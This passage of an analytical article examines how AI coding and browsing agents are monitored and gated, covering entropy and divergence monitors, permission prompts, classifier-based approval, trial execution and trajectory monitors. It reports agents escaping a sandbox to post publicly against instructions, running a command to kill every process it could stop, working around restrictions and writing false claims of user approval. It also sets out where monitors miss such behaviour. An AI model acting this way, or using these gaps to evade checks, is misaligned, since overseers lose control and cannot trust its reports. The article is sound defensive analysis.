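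A handful of cases also can't show which pattern is more common. Companies and customers publish the incidents they notice and consider serious, and people notice a missing database immediately. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI could do the missing calculation for the Hugging Face incident. It has the transcripts, and it kept the research model in restricted storage after shutting it down. Zhu and colleagues have used a base model to score the trajectories of its RL-trained version, and the same method should work here. OpenAI would first have to choose a reference model, and an obvious candidate, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack.

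## Monitoring aimed at decision points: what it catches and misses

Unlike a divergence budget, a monitor can focus on the few places where a trajectory might do harm, if it can find them. It could look for actions with serious consequences, tokens where the agent differs from a reference, or tokens where the agent's next-token probabilities are spread across several options.

### Consequence, divergence and uncertainty

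A monitor that selects actions by their consequences checks those such as payments, deletions, outgoing messages and permission changes. It has to determine what an action would do from a list of risky tools, the text of the command, or a trial run on a copy of the system. An agent finishes writing a command before any program executes it, so the monitor can check the command and block it before it runs.

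A monitor that selects by divergence needs the token probabilities that the agent and a reference model assign to the same text. Getting the reference probabilities takes an extra pass by a model that may be as large as the agent. A monitor that finishes this pass before a command executes can block the command, while one that works on stored transcripts can only report it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention such a comparison when they describe how their coding agents get commands approved.

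Uncertainty is the cheapest to measure. The usual measure is entropy, the agent's average surprise at its own choice:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

The agent already computes these probabilities to generate text, so the monitor needs no second model. The monitor can pause the agent before an action and request human input. The imitator that asks for help works similarly, but it uses disagreement between models to decide when to ask.

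The table applies the three rules to the agent with the full disk, whose reference deletes the logs 10% of the time. We assume that the reference writes a false claim of user approval in 1% of trajectories.

| What the agent does | Consequence | Divergence | Agent's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes the logs | Flags the command | 2.3 nats at the command | Zero |
| Always writes that the user approved, then deletes | Flags the command | 4.6 nats at the false claim, near zero at the command | Zero |
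| Deletes 10% of the time, like the reference | Flags the command when it occurs | Zero | 0.33 nats at the command |
| Picks evenly between two harmless wordings, where the reference picks the first 90% of the time | Nothing to flag | 0.51 nats at the wording | 0.69 nats at the wording |

The agent's uncertainty is highest for the harmless wordings and zero for the two agents that always delete the logs. Training can make an agent certain of a bad choice, and a monitor that checks only where the agent is uncertain then misses it. Measuring the reference's uncertainty instead would help in the first row, but not reliably. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO made large changes both where the base model had been unsure and where it had been confident, while SimpleRL's large changes fell more often where it had been unsure. A monitor that checked only the positions where the base model was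 unsure would therefore miss some of the largest changes.

A divergence monitor has the opposite problem. It raises too many alarms, because useful training also produces sharp divergences, often dozens in a single maths answer. The developer could limit the alarms to consequential commands that are unlikely under the reference. This would remove most of the alarms about wording, but it would miss the agent in the second row, whose divergence comes before the command. No divergence monitor can catch a mistake that the reference also makes.

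### Asking a person first

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of faults in the test. Among critical actions, it asked in 100% of cases for financial transactions and permission edits, and in 99.9% for high-stakes messages. When the agent is logged into something sensitive, such as a bank account, a "watch mode" also pauses it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI still described both measures on its help pages in June 2026 and warned that they don't eliminate all risks.

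In this design, the agent decides when to ask for confirmation, so further training can change how often it asks. Reducing the share of high-stakes messages it asks about from 99.9% to 50% takes a divergence of about 2.8 nats. Software that requires confirmation regardless of what the agent writes doesn't have this weakness.

Both designs depend on the person paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

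An experiment reported by Anthropic is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

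The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

### Classifiers that approve or block tool calls

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's classifier-based system. Actions that only read files skip the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that decides whether to block them. The model first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model checks the action again with written reasoning. This second check reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it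 also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

The default policy has more than twenty rules, covering irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

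OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, an area of the computer with limited access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from internal use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials, Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. OpenAI notes that the reviewer can also approve a risky action if the user has sufficiently authorized it.

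Outside researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the scope or the risk unclear. The table compares their results with the developers' own.

| System and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 real tool calls at Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
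| Auto mode, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, all 253 actions | 81.0% | – |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, the 160 actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto-review, synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | – |
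| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The miss rate ranges from under 1% to 81%, depending mostly on the test. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file, and following it usually conflicts openly with the user's request. Ambiguous requests are harder to judge because the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

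The 17% is Anthropic's most realistic figure, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some actions never reach the classifier. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows because the user can review them later through version control. Any fixed list has the same problem. Before auto mode starts, it suspends user permission rules that are broad enough to let an agent run any code, but Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete." Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, that red-teamers have misled it, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions.

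### How often an alarm is real

Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 95% of harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If each trajectory has three checked calls, the check flags about 30 harmless trajectories and 0.95 harmful ones per 1,000, so about 3% of the flagged trajectories are harmful.

If the check wrongly flags 1% of calls and its errors on different calls are independent, a harmless trajectory with 40 checked calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The check then flags about 330 harmless trajectories for every 0.95 harmful ones, so about 0.3% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most one call in 42,000.

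Anthropic's published rates of 0.4% and 17% give a similar result. If each trajectory has 40 checked calls and one trajectory in 1,000 is harmful, as before, about 0.6% of flagged trajectories would be harmful.

At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contain at least one blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of a blocked action from false alarms alone. We can't tell how many of Gusto's blocks prevented anything without knowing how many calls a typical session has.

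Whether so many false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. In auto mode, the agent usually has to try once more, so a low share of real alarms is tolerable. A security team that had to read 330 harmless transcripts for each harmful one would soon stop reading carefully, as the testers did after 50 prompts.

Checking fewer calls can reduce false alarms, which favours a narrow rule that selects calls by their consequences over one that flags every unusual token. In the illustration above, Auto-review examined only 7.2% of actions, so it may miss harm in the other 92.8%.

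### Trying the command before approving it

A monitor can also make fewer errors if it has more information about each action. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The standard command for this runs instructions stored in a project file. Depending on the project, those instructions might delete only files that the compiler can recreate, or they might delete the source code. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor that receives only the command can't distinguish them.

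*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the command before deciding whether to approve it. Its system, CAPER, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, cuts off the network and executes the command. It then compiles a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it attempted. A separate language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

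The test used 102 tasks in which a tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch, each paired with a safe twin that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. With a report of the command's observed effects, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only one of the 102 twins. When the same model had to predict the effects instead, it reduced harm at least as much but blocked 61.8% of the twins. So running the command mainly helped the approver recognize safe commands.

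These tasks favour CAPER because the harm isn't visible in the command's text. On SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks by other researchers, the advantage was smaller but still clear. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier, so its figure may not match the real product's. However, the agent completed fewer tasks safely with CAPER than with no approval (48.6% against 57.4%), because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

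The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. CAPER's main limitation is that it can undo only what happens inside the workspace, so it can try out a deletion but not a payment or an email to a customer.

### Checking the plan together with the action

A check at the decision point may miss what went wrong earlier, as with the planning sentence about the backups or the full-disk agent's false claim that the user had approved.

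Auto mode deals with the false claim by showing its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier would therefore see a command to delete the logs and no message approving it. Anthropic chose this design partly to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, the classifier got worse at spotting agents that exceeded their instructions.

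The drawback is that the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

There is also evidence for monitoring the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The two findings are compatible because the monitors detect different things. The agent's opinion is of little use in classifying whether the user authorized an action, but its plan may contain signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. A developer could run both monitors and stop the agent if either one flags a problem, though the false alarms from both would add up.

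People also seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one, because many may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach.

Delegation creates a similar false approval. When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if they came from the user, so anything in them looks authorized. Auto mode checks the instructions when the first agent delegates the work, while it can still compare them with what the user asked for. It checks again when the results come back, in case something the second agent read misled it.

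### Harm spread over many actions

Each step in a trajectory may look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem from internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instructions or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

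OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its behaviour in each replay. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before executing, so the low rating seems to reflect the outcome rather than the model's decision to run it.

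OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. The post doesn't mention the security tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face that same month.

A separate OpenAI monitor reviews its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief Australia. In five months it produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of trajectories, and many of those came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. That is fewer than one trajectory in 10,000, so false alarms at this level can't be much of a burden. The alert count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed, and the agent has already acted by the time the monitor reports.

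Keeping running totals is a simpler way to catch harm spread over many actions. If a monitor checks only payments above $100, an agent can make forty payments of $50 unchecked. A limit of $500 for the whole task would stop it after the tenth payment. Developers could set similar limits on the number of files deleted or people contacted.

A monitor can also keep a running total of the log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the reference's, and raise an alarm if the total reaches 10. If the reference itself were generating the tokens, the likelihood ratio would average 1 after every token, so the chance of a false alarm would be at most e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, however long the task (*Ville's inequality*). But this guarantee doesn't cover an agent that has learned something useful. The log-ratios that Zhu and colleagues measured on command-line tasks would have set off the alarm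 on a typical successful run.

The monitor could add up divergence only on the tokens inside tool calls. This would keep the same guarantee and exclude drift in the agent's reasoning, but it would also exclude the sentence in which the agent falsely claimed approval.

### Undoing and delaying actions

Every monitor misses something, so it helps if the actions it misses are reversible, but it also matters who decides whether to reverse them. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of the files each command has changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In the 102 tasks with harmful tools, the agent undid changes in 66. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, harm occurred in 35.3% of the tasks with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% with CAPER, where a separate model judges the changes before they become permanent.

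Some actions that look reversible can't be undone. In a public competition, OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but it got out of its sandbox and posted it publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The information was harmless, but if the post had contained a password, closing it wouldn't have helped.

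Delaying an irreversible action can give a monitor time to stop it. If a bank holds each of an agent's payments for an hour, a monitor that reports within 30 minutes of the end of a task can still stop a payment made in the final step. In a ten-hour task, though, a payment made in the first hour would go through long before the review. The developer could hold every payment until the task ends, but an agent that has to buy something before it can continue would be stuck.
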